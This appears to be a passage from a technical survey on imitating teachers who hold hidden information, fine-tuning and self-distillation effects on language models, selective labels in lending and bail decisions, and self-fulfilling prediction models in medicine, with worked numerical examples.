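For tasks with several decisions, Kumor and colleagues start with the last decision, assume the learner takes it over, and then check the one before it. Some early mistakes do not matter because a later action makes up for them. But a learner with enough information at each step to estimate the effects of the actions may still be unable to imitate them. In one case they construct, the teacher's first action depends on a hidden coin toss, and the second depends on a signal that combines this coin with another. The teacher earns 1 and the learner at most 0.5.

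Someone has to draw the diagram, including the quantities that nobody recorded, and a missing arrow can make the answer wrong. Drawing it is especially hard when the demonstrations are past human decisions made for reasons that were never written down. The condition also covers only what the diagram alone can guarantee. Zhang and colleagues show that imitation is sometimes still possible when the condition fails, if the numbers in the data provide information that the diagram does not.

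### Teaching risk

A learner may try to work out the teacher's goals instead of copying their actions. Haug, Tschiatschek and Singla (2018), in *Teaching Inverse Reinforcement Learners via Features and Demonstrations*, measure how far this can go wrong. They assume that the reward is a weighted sum of features, such as speed and distance from other cars, and that the learner observes only some features or combinations of them. Let w be the list of true weights, scaled to length 1. The teaching risk is

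ρ = the length of the part of w that the learner cannot observe

It is 0 if the learner observes everything that affects the reward and 1 if it observes nothing that does. If the learner matches the teacher perfectly on everything it observes, then

difference in true value ≤ ρ × (distance between the feature totals of the two policies)

Their example is a row of five cells worth −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 and 1. The learner can tell only whether it is in the middle cell. The best policy goes right and then moves back and forth between the last two cells, averaging 0.75 per step. A policy that does the same on the left averages −0.75, but it visits the middle cell equally often, so the learner sees it as an equally good copy. The teaching risk is 1 because the middle cell is worth nothing. Adding a sensor for the rightmost cell would lower the risk to 0.77, and adding another for the leftmost cell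 would lower it to 0.45.

Here, a worse demonstration can be safer than the best one. Suppose the teacher moves between the middle cell and the one to its right, for an average of 0.25. The worst copy then moves between the middle cell and the one to its left and averages −0.25, much better than the −0.75 from the worst copy of the best demonstration. Haug and colleagues also prove, under a smoothness assumption, that whenever the teaching risk is above zero, the truly best policy is not optimal under any reward the learner could express, so a learner that perfectly optimizes such a reward will still miss that policy.

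### Facts the model did not know

People who write example answers for a language model often know facts that the model does not. A common conjecture was that training on such answers teaches a model to state things it has no basis for. Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024), in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, tested this on a version of Google's PaLM 2, using simple questions such as where a place is or who founded an organisation. They counted a fact as unknown if the model never gave the right answer in 170 attempts.

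The model learned unknown facts much more slowly than known ones. When half of the training questions were unknown, accuracy on new questions peaked at 43.0%, before the model had learned most of the unknown facts, and fell to 38.8% once it had learned them all. The damage was worse when the training set contained only unknown facts, and accuracy on the facts the model had originally known best fell from 95.6% at the peak to 55.8%. Stopping early or removing the unknown facts avoided most of the harm.

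At the time, this seemed to support the conjecture, but later work points to a different main cause. In *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) reproduced the effect in newer models, with a drop of about 15 points. They then taught a model invented facts about places, some with realistic names and others with random codes. If the model was learning to answer without knowing, both kinds should have done similar damage. The realistic names made the model forget real places, more so as their number grew, whereas even a million facts about random codes did almost no harm. So the new facts seem to have done damage mainly by interfering with similar facts the model had stored.

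An earlier experiment fits this account. *How do language models learn facts?* (Zucchet, Bornschein et al., 2025) trained small models on biographies of made-up people. When training moved on to new people, the models forgot much about the old ones within a few hundred steps, before they had learned much about the new ones. A simple network that only stored associations showed the same pattern. But the models had begun to make confident false predictions about unfamiliar people even earlier, as soon as they learned facts about familiar ones, so this error can arise without a teacher that has extra knowledge.

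The drop in accuracy is therefore weaker evidence of an information gap than it seemed in 2024. The drop also reflects forgetting, because the test questions that matter most are ones the model could answer before. Another result from Gekhman and colleagues bears more directly on the gap. A teacher who knows every answer never demonstrates saying "I don't know", just as the teacher with the boxes never asks. When Gekhman and colleagues replaced the answers to unknown training questions with "I don't know", the model answered only 58.7% of the test questions but got 61.8% of those right, and further training did not lower this accuracy.

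### A teacher that has seen the solution

In distillation, a student model learns to match the outputs of a teacher model. In self-distillation, one model plays both roles, and the teacher's prompt contains something extra, such as the worked solution to a mathematics problem. The method is attractive because it gives feedback on every token without requiring a stronger model. In *Why Does Self-Distillation (Sometimes) Degrade the Reasoning Capability of LLMs?* (March 2026), Kim, Luo and colleagues found that it can also do considerable harm. They first measured how having a solution in the prompt changes a model's reasoning. They gave a 7-billion-parameter model 100 problems that it solved between an eighth and a half of the time, and counted ten words that tend to express uncertainty, including "wait", "maybe" and "check".

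| What the model saw besides the problem | Share correct | Average length in tokens | Uncertainty words per answer | Per 1,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.30 | 13,054 | 182.5 | 14.0 |
| The final write-up of a solution | 0.78 | 12,036 | 159.8 | 13.3 |
| An answer written with the full solution in view | 0.95 | 2,808 | 24.1 | 8.6 |
| The full solution, including the reasoning | 0.98 | 1,873 | 8.8 | 4.7 |

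Answers written with the full solution were much shorter, which explains part of the fall from 182.5 to 8.8. But the words also became about a third as frequent, as the last column (calculated from the others) shows.

Kim and colleagues then trained the model on 800 correct answers it had written without help, and separately on 800 it had written with the solution in view. The table shows the scores on four mathematics tests, which the model took without seeing any solutions.

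| Test | Before training | After 800 unguided answers | After 800 guided answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME24 | 54.79 | 51.04 | 20.21 |
| AIME25 | 37.92 | 40.00 | 12.71 |
| AMC23 | 89.06 | 87.66 | 57.03 |
| MATH500 | 92.19 | 90.93 | 65.52 |

Every training answer in both sets was correct, so checking the final answers would not have revealed a problem. The guided answers are good for someone who has the solution. A model that reasons the same way without the solution commits early and rarely goes back. Writing "wait" and checking a step is a little like asking about the boxes, since it takes effort that is worthwhile only for someone who does not already know the answer.

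The two sets of answers also differed in length, about 2,000 tokens against 12,000, so we cannot tell from this comparison alone whether the missing doubt caused the drop. Kim and colleagues therefore trained the model by ordinary reinforcement learning, which rewards correct final answers, but added a penalty for each use of the ten words, even in a correct answer. The answers became shorter and the scores fell, though by less than with self-distillation. The researchers suggest that the drop was smaller because a model can express doubt in other words.

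This is good evidence that suppressing such words can lower performance, but it does not show how much of the larger drop had the same cause. A penalty on "check" may also discourage the checking itself, so the test cannot separate the effect of expressing doubt from the effect of the work that usually follows.

In a third experiment, the student wrote its own attempts and the teacher, which could see the full solution, scored each token. AIME24 performance fell by about 40%. When the teacher saw only the final write-up, performance still fell, but by less. Updating the teacher along with the student made things worse, because the student's growing confidence carried over to the teacher.

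The averaging result also holds for language models. *Overcoming Scaling Limits in On-Policy Self-Distillation for LLM Reasoning* (Hossain, Kousar and Tourni, 2026) proves that the best student reproduces the teacher's token probabilities averaged over the solutions the teacher might have seen. The remaining loss equals the information the teacher's next token carries about the solution beyond what the student can see, which is one bit in the two-box example. An average of several confident teachers is at least as spread out as the teachers are. So a student can become less certain about the next token and still write fewer expressions of doubt, just as the imitator opens a box at random without asking.

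### How much the solution adds

Self-distillation had looked much better in earlier work. Hübotter and colleagues, whose method Kim and colleagues used in the third experiment, reported higher accuracy and shorter answers in science, tool use and programming. Kim and colleagues think the variety of the tasks explains the difference. The chemistry questions came in only six types, and the test used the same types. The mathematics training covered about 14,000 different problems, and the tests used others. When Kim and colleagues trained on at most 128 mathematics problems, self-distillation quickly reached high training scores with answers up to eight times shorter. With 512 problems, it began to fall behind ordinary reinforcement learning. On unfamiliar tests, it did worst after training on the fewest problems. A student may hardly need to express doubt on a narrow task it has practised,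 so good results there can hide the loss.

Model size also seems to matter. In September 2026, Hossain and colleagues found that self-distillation with a solution raised competition mathematics scores by 3.05 points for a model with 1.7 billion parameters, 1.98 for one with 4 billion, and only 0.14 for one with 8 billion. To find out where the solution helped, they cut off the student's attempts partway and let the teacher and the student continue from the same point. In attempts that had originally failed, the smallest model reached the right answer 77% of the time with the solution and 37% without it, a gap of 40 points. In attempts that had succeeded, the figures were 99% and 95%. For the 4-billion-parameter model, the gap on failed attempts was only 17 points. The solution therefore helps most where the student is least able to reproduce what the teacher does, and it helps less as the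 student improves.

Even when a student improves, the teacher's access to the solution may not be the cause. Some models can either reason at length before answering or reply directly, and the usual method pairs a teacher that reasons with a student that replies directly. This gives the teacher an advantage even without a solution. Zhang, Chow and colleagues (2026) tested such a teacher with and without solutions in *What Does Privileged Information Add to On-Policy Self-Distillation?* After 100 training steps, a small Qwen model had gained 1.8 points when the teacher had no solution, 1.7 when it had the answer to a different problem, and 3.1 when it had a polished solution. The extra 1.3 points from the polished solution were no longer statistically significant after correcting for the six kinds of solution tested. In a second model, SmolLM3, a full solution with all its reasoning added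 2 points halfway through training, but by the end every version had fallen below its starting point.

*Privileged Information Does Not Guarantee Privileged Guidance* (Qiu and Agarwal, October 2026) reports that a teacher model can use a solution well and still not teach better. On problems that an 8-billion-parameter model had failed twelve times in a row, seeing the solution raised its success rate from 0% to 58.6%. But when models checked partial attempts for errors with the solution in view, they caught only 13 to 25.5% of them. When students answered directly, those whose teachers saw only the problem did better than those whose teachers also saw the solution, by 15.2 points with 4-billion-parameter models and 8.6 points with 8-billion-parameter models. With 1.7-billion-parameter models, the 1.4-point difference could have been due to chance. When students reasoned at length, the differences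 were small and mixed.

These results are compatible with the harm that Kim and colleagues found, because the training differed. Most of the gains came from students that practised with short, direct answers. When Zhang, Chow and colleagues had the students practise with long reasoning, which is closer to what Kim and colleagues did, both models got worse. But the same experiments cast some doubt on the explanation for the harm. The teachers discouraged words such as "wait" in both kinds of practice, although only practice with long reasoning did harm, and relaxing the training pressure on these words barely changed how often the students used them.

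Imitating a teacher who has the solution can probably damage a model's reasoning, but it is less certain that the loss of expressed doubt is the main reason. The models in these experiments had at most 8 billion parameters, so we can't conclude much about the strongest current systems. If the trend that Hossain and colleagues found continues, a solution would add even less in those systems, but they tested only three sizes of one model family, which is thin evidence for a trend.

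### Correcting the learner or limiting the teacher

One remedy is to let the teacher respond to what the learner does. In an algorithm called DAgger, the learner acts, and the teacher then says what they would have done in the situation the learner has reached. Suppose the learner may open a second box if the first is empty. The teacher never opens an empty box first, so recordings of the teacher don't show what to do after opening one. A teacher who is present can point to the other box, so the learner learns to switch.

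Ortega and colleagues prove that a version of this also prevents self-delusion. The learner predicts the teacher's action, takes its own action, and continues from there, but its training score depends only on the probability it gave to the teacher's choice. With enough training, the learner treats its past actions as interventions when it makes predictions. This method needs a live teacher. They describe learning from recordings alone as an open problem, because once the learner departs from a recording, there is no record of what would have come next. Switching to another recording that begins with the learner's action may not help, because it may come from a round in which the prize was in the other box.

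With extra assumptions, recordings can be enough for the best possible imitation. Shao, Kleine Buening and Kwiatkowska (2025), in *Causal Imitation Learning under Expert-Observable and Expert-Unobservable Confounding*, give the example of airline prices. The experts who set them know about seasonal events that are missing from the data, and the prices also vary with operating costs that the experts did not know at the time. The learner can infer something about the events from the history h. The best it can do is

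π(h) = the average of the expert's intended action, given h

Simply averaging the recorded prices would mix in the costs. Shao and colleagues assume that the costs add to the price, average out to zero and are unrelated to costs more than k steps earlier. The costs then cancel when averaged over cases that share the same history up to k steps ago, which lets the learner separate them from the expert's intentions. This becomes harder as k grows, because the older history is less informative about the present.

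But none of these methods would get the learner to ask about the boxes. A teacher who knows where the prize is will never recommend asking, however often the learner consults them. The learner needs some information about rewards. Weihs and colleagues combine the two kinds of training:

total loss = w × (imitation loss) + (1 − w) × (reinforcement learning loss)

In each situation, the weight w depends on how well a second model can predict the teacher's actions from what the learner sees. When the predictions are good, w is close to 1 and the learner imitates; when they are poor, w is close to 0 and it learns by trial and error. Across a range of navigation and coordination tasks, this method did better than imitation alone, reinforcement learning alone or fixed combinations of the two. *A Bayesian Solution To The Imitation Gap* instead has the designer specify in advance how large a penalty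 exploration is likely to carry, for cases where the learner can't observe rewards during training.

Hossain and colleagues apply a similar idea to language models. They train the student only on its own attempts that reached the right answer, where it could mostly have continued correctly without help. They usually show the teacher another of the student's attempts, typically a failed one, instead of a written solution. This improved all three sizes of model, including the largest, by 3.2 to 3.8 points. The method requires several attempts at each problem and a reliable way to check the final answers.

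Researchers can also make the teacher easier to imitate. Weihs and colleagues found that learners did best with teachers whose view was closest to their own. *Better than Your Teacher* (2024) analyses a trade-off for language-model agents, in which extra information improves the teacher's decisions but widens the gap between what the teacher does and what the learner can reproduce. As a compromise, it proposes a teacher that uses the extra information but stays within a set distance of what it would have done without it. *RAIL* trains the teacher together with a representation of what the learner can see, and reports that the gap is small and the learner performs well.

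In the box example, not telling the teacher where the prize is would solve the problem. The teacher would then have to ask and would earn 0.9 instead of 1, but the learner could copy everything the teacher did and earn 0.9 too.

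## When past decisions determine which outcomes are recorded

A loan officer who interviews applicants learns things that never reach the bank's files. A bank can train a program to predict who will repay rather than to copy its officers' decisions, but the officers' extra knowledge still affects the result because the files record repayment only for applicants the officers approved.

Suppose 100 applicants have low credit scores. A bank's loan officers interview all of them and approve 20, of whom 18 repay. Of the 80 they refuse, 32 would have repaid, but the bank can't know this. A model that uses only credit scores will estimate from the 20 recorded outcomes that people with low scores repay 90% of the time. If the bank holds back some of the approved loans from training and tests the model on them, the test confirms the figure. But if the bank lends to all 100 applicants, only 50 will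 repay.

### What the records leave open

Outcomes that exist only for the cases earlier decisions let through are selective labels. De-Arteaga and colleagues point out that a model trained on them estimates

P(repays | low score, approved) = 18/20 = 90%

when the decision calls for

P(repays | low score) = 50/100 = 50%

Both figures are correct, but the 90% describes people with low scores who also did well in an interview. The bank would be applying it to people when it knows only their scores.

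Suppose a repaid loan is worth 1 and a default −3, counting the harm to the borrower as well as the bank. Lending is worthwhile if more than 75% of applicants repay. Lending to all 100 is worth 90 − 30 = 60 by the model's estimate, but its true value is 50 − 150 = −100. Refusing everyone is worth 0, which is the best that a rule based on the score alone can do here, so the regret is 100. The officers' choices were worth 18 − 6 = 12.

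Without any assumption about the people it refused, the bank can conclude very little. If u is the share of them who would have repaid, then

true repayment rate = 0.2 × 90% + 0.8 × u

Since u could be anything from 0 to 100%, the true rate could be anything from 18% to 98%. The range would be just as wide with a million applicants in the same proportions.

*From Biased Selective Labels to Pseudo-Labels* (2024) lists studies of the same problem in hiring, child welfare, financial auditing, content moderation and wildlife conservation. *Robust Design and Evaluation of Predictive Algorithms under Unobserved Confounding* (Rambachan, Coston and Kennedy, 2022) gives a medical example in which the records contain a diagnosis only for patients whose doctors ordered a heart test.

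### What reweighting can repair

Sometimes the files can be used to explain which outcomes are missing. At another branch of the bank, for example, officers held no interviews and looked only at whether an applicant had a steady job, which was on file. Of 100 applicants with low scores, 40 had a steady job. The officers approved 30 of these, and 24 repaid. They also approved 10 of the 60 without a steady job, and 3 repaid.

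Among approved applicants, 27 of 40 repaid, or 67.5%. This is too high for the whole group because people with jobs are overrepresented. To correct it, an analyst can divide each approved applicant by the chance of approval for someone with the same features. Each person with a job then counts as 4/3 of a person and each person without one as 6, so the estimated number of repayments is

24 × 4/3 + 3 × 6 = 50 out of 100

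This is correct as long as the officers' choices within each job category were unrelated to who would repay. Statisticians then call the unrecorded outcomes "missing at random", even if officers strongly favoured people with jobs.

At the first branch, approval depended on the interview, which is not on file. The files show only that every applicant with a low score had a 20% chance of approval, so each approved applicant counts as 5. The 18 who repaid become 90 and the 2 who defaulted become 10, so the estimated repayment rate is still 90%. Chen, Li and Mao (2025) note in *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* that standard methods could correct the bias if the analyst had everything the decision makers saw. Otherwise, the outcomes are missing not at random, and correcting the bias usually requires additional information.

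Reweighting also fails if some applicants have no chance of approval, because the data then include no similar applicants to weight more heavily. De-Arteaga and colleagues consider this common. For instance, people arrested for murder in New Hampshire may be ineligible for release before trial. The researchers suggest accepting the experts' judgment in such cases. If loan officers would almost never approve a certain kind of applicant, the training data would list those applicants as defaults.

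The researchers tested this method on records from a child maltreatment hotline in Allegheny County, using only the first call about each of 47,305 children. They wanted to predict whether a child would be placed outside the home within two years, but they could see this outcome only for calls that workers had chosen to investigate. On the real data, the added labels made little difference to overall performance, probably because the workers' decisions to drop a call were rarely predictable enough for the method to add a label. The researchers then altered the data so that all the dropped calls were harmless. A model trained only on investigated cases did poorly on the altered data, but this showed up only when the test included the dropped calls.

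The method assumes that experts who agree are right. If all the officers share a prejudice, it will enter the training data as if it were a fact about the applicants. De-Arteaga and colleagues acknowledge that the method also does not address information that leads officers to treat applicants differently when they look similar in the data.

### Testing a model on a lenient officer's loans

Officers differ in how readily they approve loans. *The Selective Labels Problem* (Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues, 2017) proposed a test called contraction, which uses such differences to compare a model with human decision makers without guessing any missing outcomes.

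Suppose the bank assigns applicants to its officers at random, whatever their scores. A lenient officer approves 80 out of 100, and 12 of them default. A strict officer approves 60 out of another 100, and 9 default. To compare the model with the strict officer using only recorded outcomes, the analyst has the model rank the lenient officer's 80 loans by predicted risk and removes the riskiest 20. If 6 of those 20 had defaulted, the remaining 60 loans include 6 defaults, compared with 9 for the strict officer at the same approval rate.

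The comparison depends on applicants being randomly assigned to officers. If the lenient officer got better applicants, the 60 remaining loans could look good even if the model ranked them badly. Contraction also can't test a model at approval rates above the lenient officer's, which is 80% here.

The test is also limited because the lenient officer has already turned away 20 people, some of whom the model might have approved. It therefore evaluates the model only on applicants the officer approved. If the officer's interviews caught risks that the scores miss, the model could pass the test and still do badly without the officer. This problem is smaller when the officer is more lenient.

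### Random assignment as an instrument

Random assignment can also narrow the range left by the refused applicants' unknown outcomes. Suppose the officer who approved 20 of the 100 applicants with low scores is strict, and a lenient officer approves 60 of another 100 such applicants, and 44 of those 60 repay. The true repayment rate in the lenient officer's group is between 44%, if none of the 40 refused applicants would have repaid, and 84%, if all of them would have. Because the bank assigned applicants to officers at random, the true rate should be about the same in both groups, so the bank can replace its range of 18% to 98% with 44% to 84%.

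Economists call the assignment an instrument, meaning something that changes who gets a loan but is unrelated to who would repay one. Chen and colleagues require that officers differ in whom they approve, and that the assignment be unrelated to applicants' hidden traits and to whether they would repay, once the analyst accounts for recorded features. An officer who improved repayment by chasing late payers would break the second condition.

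With a stronger assumption, the same data give a single number instead of a range. For two officers, the formula that Chen and colleagues analyse becomes

repayment rate = (difference in share repaid) / (difference in share approved) = (44% − 18%) / (60% − 20%) = 65%

The true rate is 50%. If the lenient officer approves everyone the strict one would, the formula gives the repayment rate of the 40 applicants whom only the lenient officer approves. These 40 are worse risks than the 20 whom both approve, but better than the 40 whom both refuse. Chen and colleagues prove that the formula is correct only if the hidden traits that make officers disagree about an applicant are unrelated to repayment. They consider this assumption too strong for many cases, so they also derive ranges and train models to do as well as possible in the worst case within those ranges.

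The formula can fail badly when decision makers differ in skill. *Symmetry, presumptions, and the judges design* (2026) gives an example of three judges who decide whether people are liable for negligence. Out of every 1,000 people, 600 were negligent. The best judge finds 570 of these liable, along with 20 who were careful, and the worst finds 330 liable, along with 180 who were careful. If we learned the truth only about people found liable, the formula would put the share of negligent people at (57% − 33%) / (59% − 51%) = 300%, which is impossible. A smaller difference in skill could produce a wrong answer that looks plausible. The range, 57% to 82%, still contains the true 60% because it relies only on random assignment.

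*Measuring Racial Discrimination in Bail Decisions* starts with a hypothetical judge who is assigned cases as if at random and releases nearly everyone. The misconduct rate among the people she releases would be close to the rate for all defendants. Real judges are stricter, so the study extrapolates from their release rates. It does not assume that a lenient judge would release everyone a stricter judge would.

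The estimated repayment rate for all applicants depends heavily on how one extrapolates from the two loan officers. The repayment rate among approved applicants falls from 90% to 73% as approvals rise from 20% to 60%, and a straight line through these points reaches 57% at full approval. The share of all applicants who were approved and repaid rises from 18% to 44%, and extending that line to full approval gives 70%. The estimates would differ much less if an officer had approved 95% of applicants.

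### Limits on the hidden difference

Many banks have no random assignment to work with. Rambachan and colleagues instead have the analyst state how much refused and approved applicants could differ. For people with the same recorded features, the analyst sets two limits:

lower limit ≤ P(repays | refused) − P(repays | approved) ≤ upper limit

The records show the repayment rate for approved applicants. Combined with the limits, that rate gives a range for refused applicants, and therefore for all applicants. The table shows these ranges for the strict officer's 100 applicants, alongside the ranges from random assignment. Lending is profitable only when the repayment rate is above 75%.

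| Assumption about the refused applicants | Possible repayment rate for all 100 | Lend to everyone? |
|---|---|---|
| None | 18% to 98% | Unclear |
| They repay as often as approved applicants | 90% | Yes |
| Their rate is 0 to 10 points lower | 82% to 90% | Yes |
| Their rate is 0 to 30 points lower | 66% to 90% | Unclear |
| Their rate is 30 to 60 points lower | 42% to 66% | No |
| Random assignment to the two officers | 44% to 84% | Unclear |
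| The same, and those the lenient officer refused are no better than that officer's 40 extra approvals | 44% to 70% | No |

Among approved applicants, 90% repaid, while 40% of the refused applicants would have, so the true difference is 50 percentage points. An analyst who assumed a difference of at most 10 points would get a narrow range and make the wrong decision. A narrow range may therefore reflect a strong assumption more than good data.

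The analyst can calculate the difference at which the conclusion changes, instead of defending one limit. Setting 90% − 0.8 × difference equal to 75% gives about 19 points. People who know the business can then judge whether the interviews could have separated applicants by that much.

Other data can help set the limits. Some refused applicants borrow elsewhere, and their record with other lenders is a clue to how they would have repaid this one. An instrument can also set limits, and Rambachan and colleagues treat it as one of several sources. With the two officers above, the repayment rate of the strict officer's refused applicants must be between 32.5% and 82.5%. Sampling error aside, the bank can therefore be sure that this rate is at least 7.5 points lower than that of the approved applicants.

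Rambachan and colleagues applied their method to personal loan applications at Commonwealth Bank of Australia. Changing the assumptions about hidden factors considerably changed which applicants looked risky. When the researchers ignored hidden factors, a benchmark credit score appeared more accurate for applicants with higher incomes. They then calculated how strong the hidden factors would have to be for this gap to disappear. In lending, applicants also decide whether to accept the terms offered, so even a perfect account of the loan officers' reasoning would not fully explain which outcomes are missing.

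### Judges, bail and the aims that records omit

*Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2018) compared an algorithm with judges who decide whether to release defendants before trial. The cases came from New York City, where the law required judges to consider only the risk that a defendant would fail to appear in court. In the main results, "crime" means failing to appear. The researchers trained the algorithm on released defendants and simulated what would have happened if it had chosen whom to release.

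In one simulation, the algorithm could either reduce crime by up to 24.7% without jailing more people or reduce jailing by up to 41.9% without increasing crime. Every category of crime fell, including violent crime, and the researchers found that the algorithm could achieve these gains while also reducing racial disparities.

These figures partly depend on estimates of missing outcomes. An algorithm that jails fewer people has to release some whom the judges jailed, and the researchers used released defendants with similar records to estimate how those people would have behaved. If the judges had noticed something worrying about them in court, these estimates would make the algorithm look better than it is. Because cases were assigned to judges almost at random, Kleinberg and colleagues could check for this by taking the defendants whom lenient judges had released, letting the algorithm choose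 which of them to jail, and comparing the results with those of stricter judges. The algorithm still did better, which is fairly strong evidence that hidden information does not explain the whole gain.

A different objection is that judges may have aims besides preventing the recorded outcome. Kleinberg and colleagues anticipated part of this objection, so they also looked at violent crime and race. But other aims may not show up in the data. For example, a judge may be more lenient towards younger defendants or those with unusual family circumstances (UChicago Crime Lab, 2024). Suppose a judge releases a mother with a 30% risk of missing court and jails a single man with a 25% risk. An algorithm that swapped them would improve the recorded outcome, but if the judge was right about how jailing the mother would affect her children, the swap would do more harm than good.

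Complete records would not solve this problem. *Ground(less) Truth* (Guerdan, Wu and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes missing outcomes from outcomes that only approximate what people care about, such as an arrest used as a sign of a crime. It also discusses cases where people care about more than the predicted risk. If a court released everybody for a year, it would learn who fails to appear, but not how to weigh a missed hearing against the time a child spends without a detained parent.

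Later evidence suggests that many judges' departures from an algorithm don't reflect useful private information. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, by Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, studies bail judges who could override an algorithm's recommendation. It compares each judge with the algorithm at the judge's own release rate, so that judges don't look less accurate just because they prefer to release more people. When judges overrode the recommendation, 90% of them did worse than the algorithm, and most did no better than random choice.

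The law in that setting requires judges to consider only the risk of misconduct, so pursuing other aims would be a weaker defence of their decisions than it might be elsewhere. But the result concerns judges who already had an algorithm's advice, and a minority of them did no worse than the algorithm. It gives a bank little reason to assume that its officers' interviews are worthless.

### Accuracy and fairness with missing outcomes

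Missing outcomes also make it hard to tell whether a fairer algorithm would have to be less accurate. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels*, which Liu, Molinari and Velez released in June 2026 and revised in October, addresses this problem. It describes an algorithm by its error rate in each of two groups and the size of its unfairness. An algorithm is on the frontier if no other does at least as well on all three measures and better on at least one. A similar comparison can decide whether a hiring procedure is legal in the United States. A procedure with a disparate impact is unlawful if an alternative would serve the employer's legitimate interests with less discriminatory impact.

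If outcomes are missing, nobody knows exactly where an algorithm or the frontier lies. Each way of filling in the missing outcomes can move both, so an analyst has to use the same filled-in outcomes for the algorithm and for every alternative. Liu, Molinari and Velez reduce this comparison to a manageable calculation when accuracy is measured by the share of wrong decisions and fairness by how equal approval rates are. They make no assumption about why outcomes are missing. Their method can show that an existing yes-or-no algorithm is off the frontier however one fills in the missing outcomes. In that case, they construct a single replacement that is more accurate for both groups and no less fair, whichever way one fills in the outcomes.

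An example shows how this can be known without the missing outcomes. Suppose that each of the two groups contains 100 applicants of type P and 100 of type Q. In each group, officers approved 80 applicants of type P, and 70 repaid, so between 70 and 90 would have repaid if everyone had received a loan. They approved 70 of type Q, and 15 repaid, so between 15 and 45 would have repaid. If a program refuses everyone of type P and approves everyone of type Q, reversing both decisions leaves each group's approval rate unchanged. In each group, wrong decisions fall from 70–90 to 10–30 for type P, and from 55–85 to 15–45 for type Q. The same conclusion cannot be drawn for the original applicants with low scores, because their repayment rate could be anywhere from 18% to 98%, which includes rates on both sides of one half.

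If outcomes are missing at random and every kind of case has some chance of having its outcome recorded, reweighting locates the frontier exactly, apart from sampling error. This also works for other measures of accuracy and fairness. An analyst can then test statistically whether a less discriminatory alternative exists. For the bank with the interviews, this would mean making the same assumption that led to the estimate of 90%. Liu, Molinari and Velez were still preparing software and applications to real data in October, so it isn't yet clear how often the version without assumptions will give a useful answer.

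Both versions treat the population as fixed. *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* (2026) considers hiring and lending over time, where decisions can also change the people who apply later. It shows that simple ways of handling the missing outcomes do not guarantee long-term fairness. It proposes predicting the missing outcomes with a second model and accounting separately for the bias that these predictions introduce into the measure of fairness.

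## When acting on a wrong model produces data that confirm it

A bank's decisions determine which repayments it sees, and they can also change whether people repay. In an example from *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026), a model rates an applicant as risky, so the lender charges a higher interest rate. The larger payments may then cause the default that the model predicted. Machine-learning researchers call this performative prediction. A survey, *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), describes it with a function D(θ), which gives the data that result from deploying a model with parameters θ. A model can therefore fit the data well partly because it helped produce them.

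### Treating the wrong patients

Van Amsterdam and colleagues give the example of a medical centre that offers radiotherapy to people with end-stage cancer. The treatment has side effects, and experts advise using less of it. The centre decides to reserve it for the patients likely to live longest, assuming the side effects are justifiable for them. Researchers use past records to build a model that predicts six-month survival from how fast a tumour grows. Patients with fast-growing tumours tend to die sooner, so the model gives them a lower chance of survival. But fast-growing tumours also respond better to radiotherapy.

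Suppose there are 100 patients of each kind, with these chances of surviving six months:

| Tumour | With radiotherapy | Without radiotherapy |
|---|---|---|
| Slow-growing | 70% | 70% |
| Fast-growing | 50% | 30% |

At first the centre treats everyone, and 120 of the 200 patients survive. The model correctly learns that the survival rate with treatment is 70% for slow-growing tumours and 50% for fast-growing ones. The centre then treats only patients whose predicted survival is above 60%. This means it keeps treating patients with slow-growing tumours, who don't benefit, and stops treating those with fast-growing tumours, who do. The number of survivors falls to 100. If the centre had treated only the fast-growing tumours, it could have halved the number of treatments without any additional deaths.

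Hospitals often judge such a model by its discrimination, meaning how well it separates patients who will survive from those who won't. The usual measure is the area under the curve, or AUC. This is the chance that the model gave a randomly chosen survivor a higher prediction than a randomly chosen patient who died, with a tie counting as half. A model that guesses scores 0.5 and a perfect one scores 1. If a model makes only two different predictions, its AUC is the average of the share of survivors who had the higher prediction and the share of non-survivors who had the lower one.

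AUC before = (70/120 + 50/80) / 2 = 0.60

AUC after = (70/100 + 70/100) / 2 = 0.70

Twenty more people die within six months, and the model's score goes up. The patients who lost their treatment were the ones the model had predicted would do badly, so their deaths make its ranking look better.

### When a rising AUC means harm

Van Amsterdam and colleagues call a model self-fulfilling if its AUC stays the same or rises after deployment, and harmful if some group of patients does worse than before. They prove that a model can be both. Their theorem covers two groups of patients, a treatment that each patient either gets or doesn't, and an outcome that either happens or doesn't. It assumes that

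- doctors previously treated everyone or no one;
- they now treat one group and not the other, according to the model;
- the share of patients in each group has not changed.

The simplest case is a treatment that makes the predicted outcome more likely in both groups. Doctors now treat only the group with the higher prediction. If they treated no one before, that group's outcome rate goes up. If they treated everyone before, the other group's rate goes down. Either way, the gap between the two rates widens, which makes the groups easier to tell apart and raises the AUC. When the outcome is survival, the first change helps patients and the second harms them, but the AUC rises in both cases.

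The meaning of a change in the AUC therefore depends on what doctors did before and whether the predicted outcome is good.

| What the model predicts, and whom doctors now treat | Whom they treated before | If the AUC rises | If the AUC falls |
|---|---|---|---|
| A good outcome; patients likely to have it | Everyone | Harm | Benefit |
| A good outcome; patients likely to have it | No one | Benefit | Harm |
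| A bad outcome; patients at high risk | Everyone | Benefit | Harm |
| A bad outcome; patients at high risk | No one | Harm | Benefit |

The last row includes many preventive treatments. Suppose half of all patients have a 30% risk of a heart attack and the other half a 10% risk. Doctors start giving the first group a drug that cuts their risk to 15%. Heart attacks fall from 20% to 12.5% of all patients, but the AUC drops from 0.66 to 0.56 because the two groups' risks are now closer. *When Predictions Shape Reality* describes a similar case, in which a hospital predicts which patients will soon be readmitted and then helps them stay well. A hospital that withdrew such a model because its accuracy had dropped would lose that benefit.

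Good performance before deployment does not protect against harm either. The theorem's conditions do not include the model's AUC on past patients or its performance at other hospitals, because harm depends on how the treatment affects the patients whose care changes.

Van Amsterdam and colleagues also simulated many combinations of group sizes, survival rates and treatment effects. Even when they kept only treatments that help on average, some settings produced both harm and a higher AUC, with increases sometimes exceeding 0.1. This did not require extreme treatment effects or large differences in effect between the groups. The simulations used no patient data, so they can't show how often hospitals run into the problem. But doctors do use predictions this way, such as when they use prognostic scores for small cell lung cancer to spare patients with poor prospects from aggressive treatment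 that would probably be futile.

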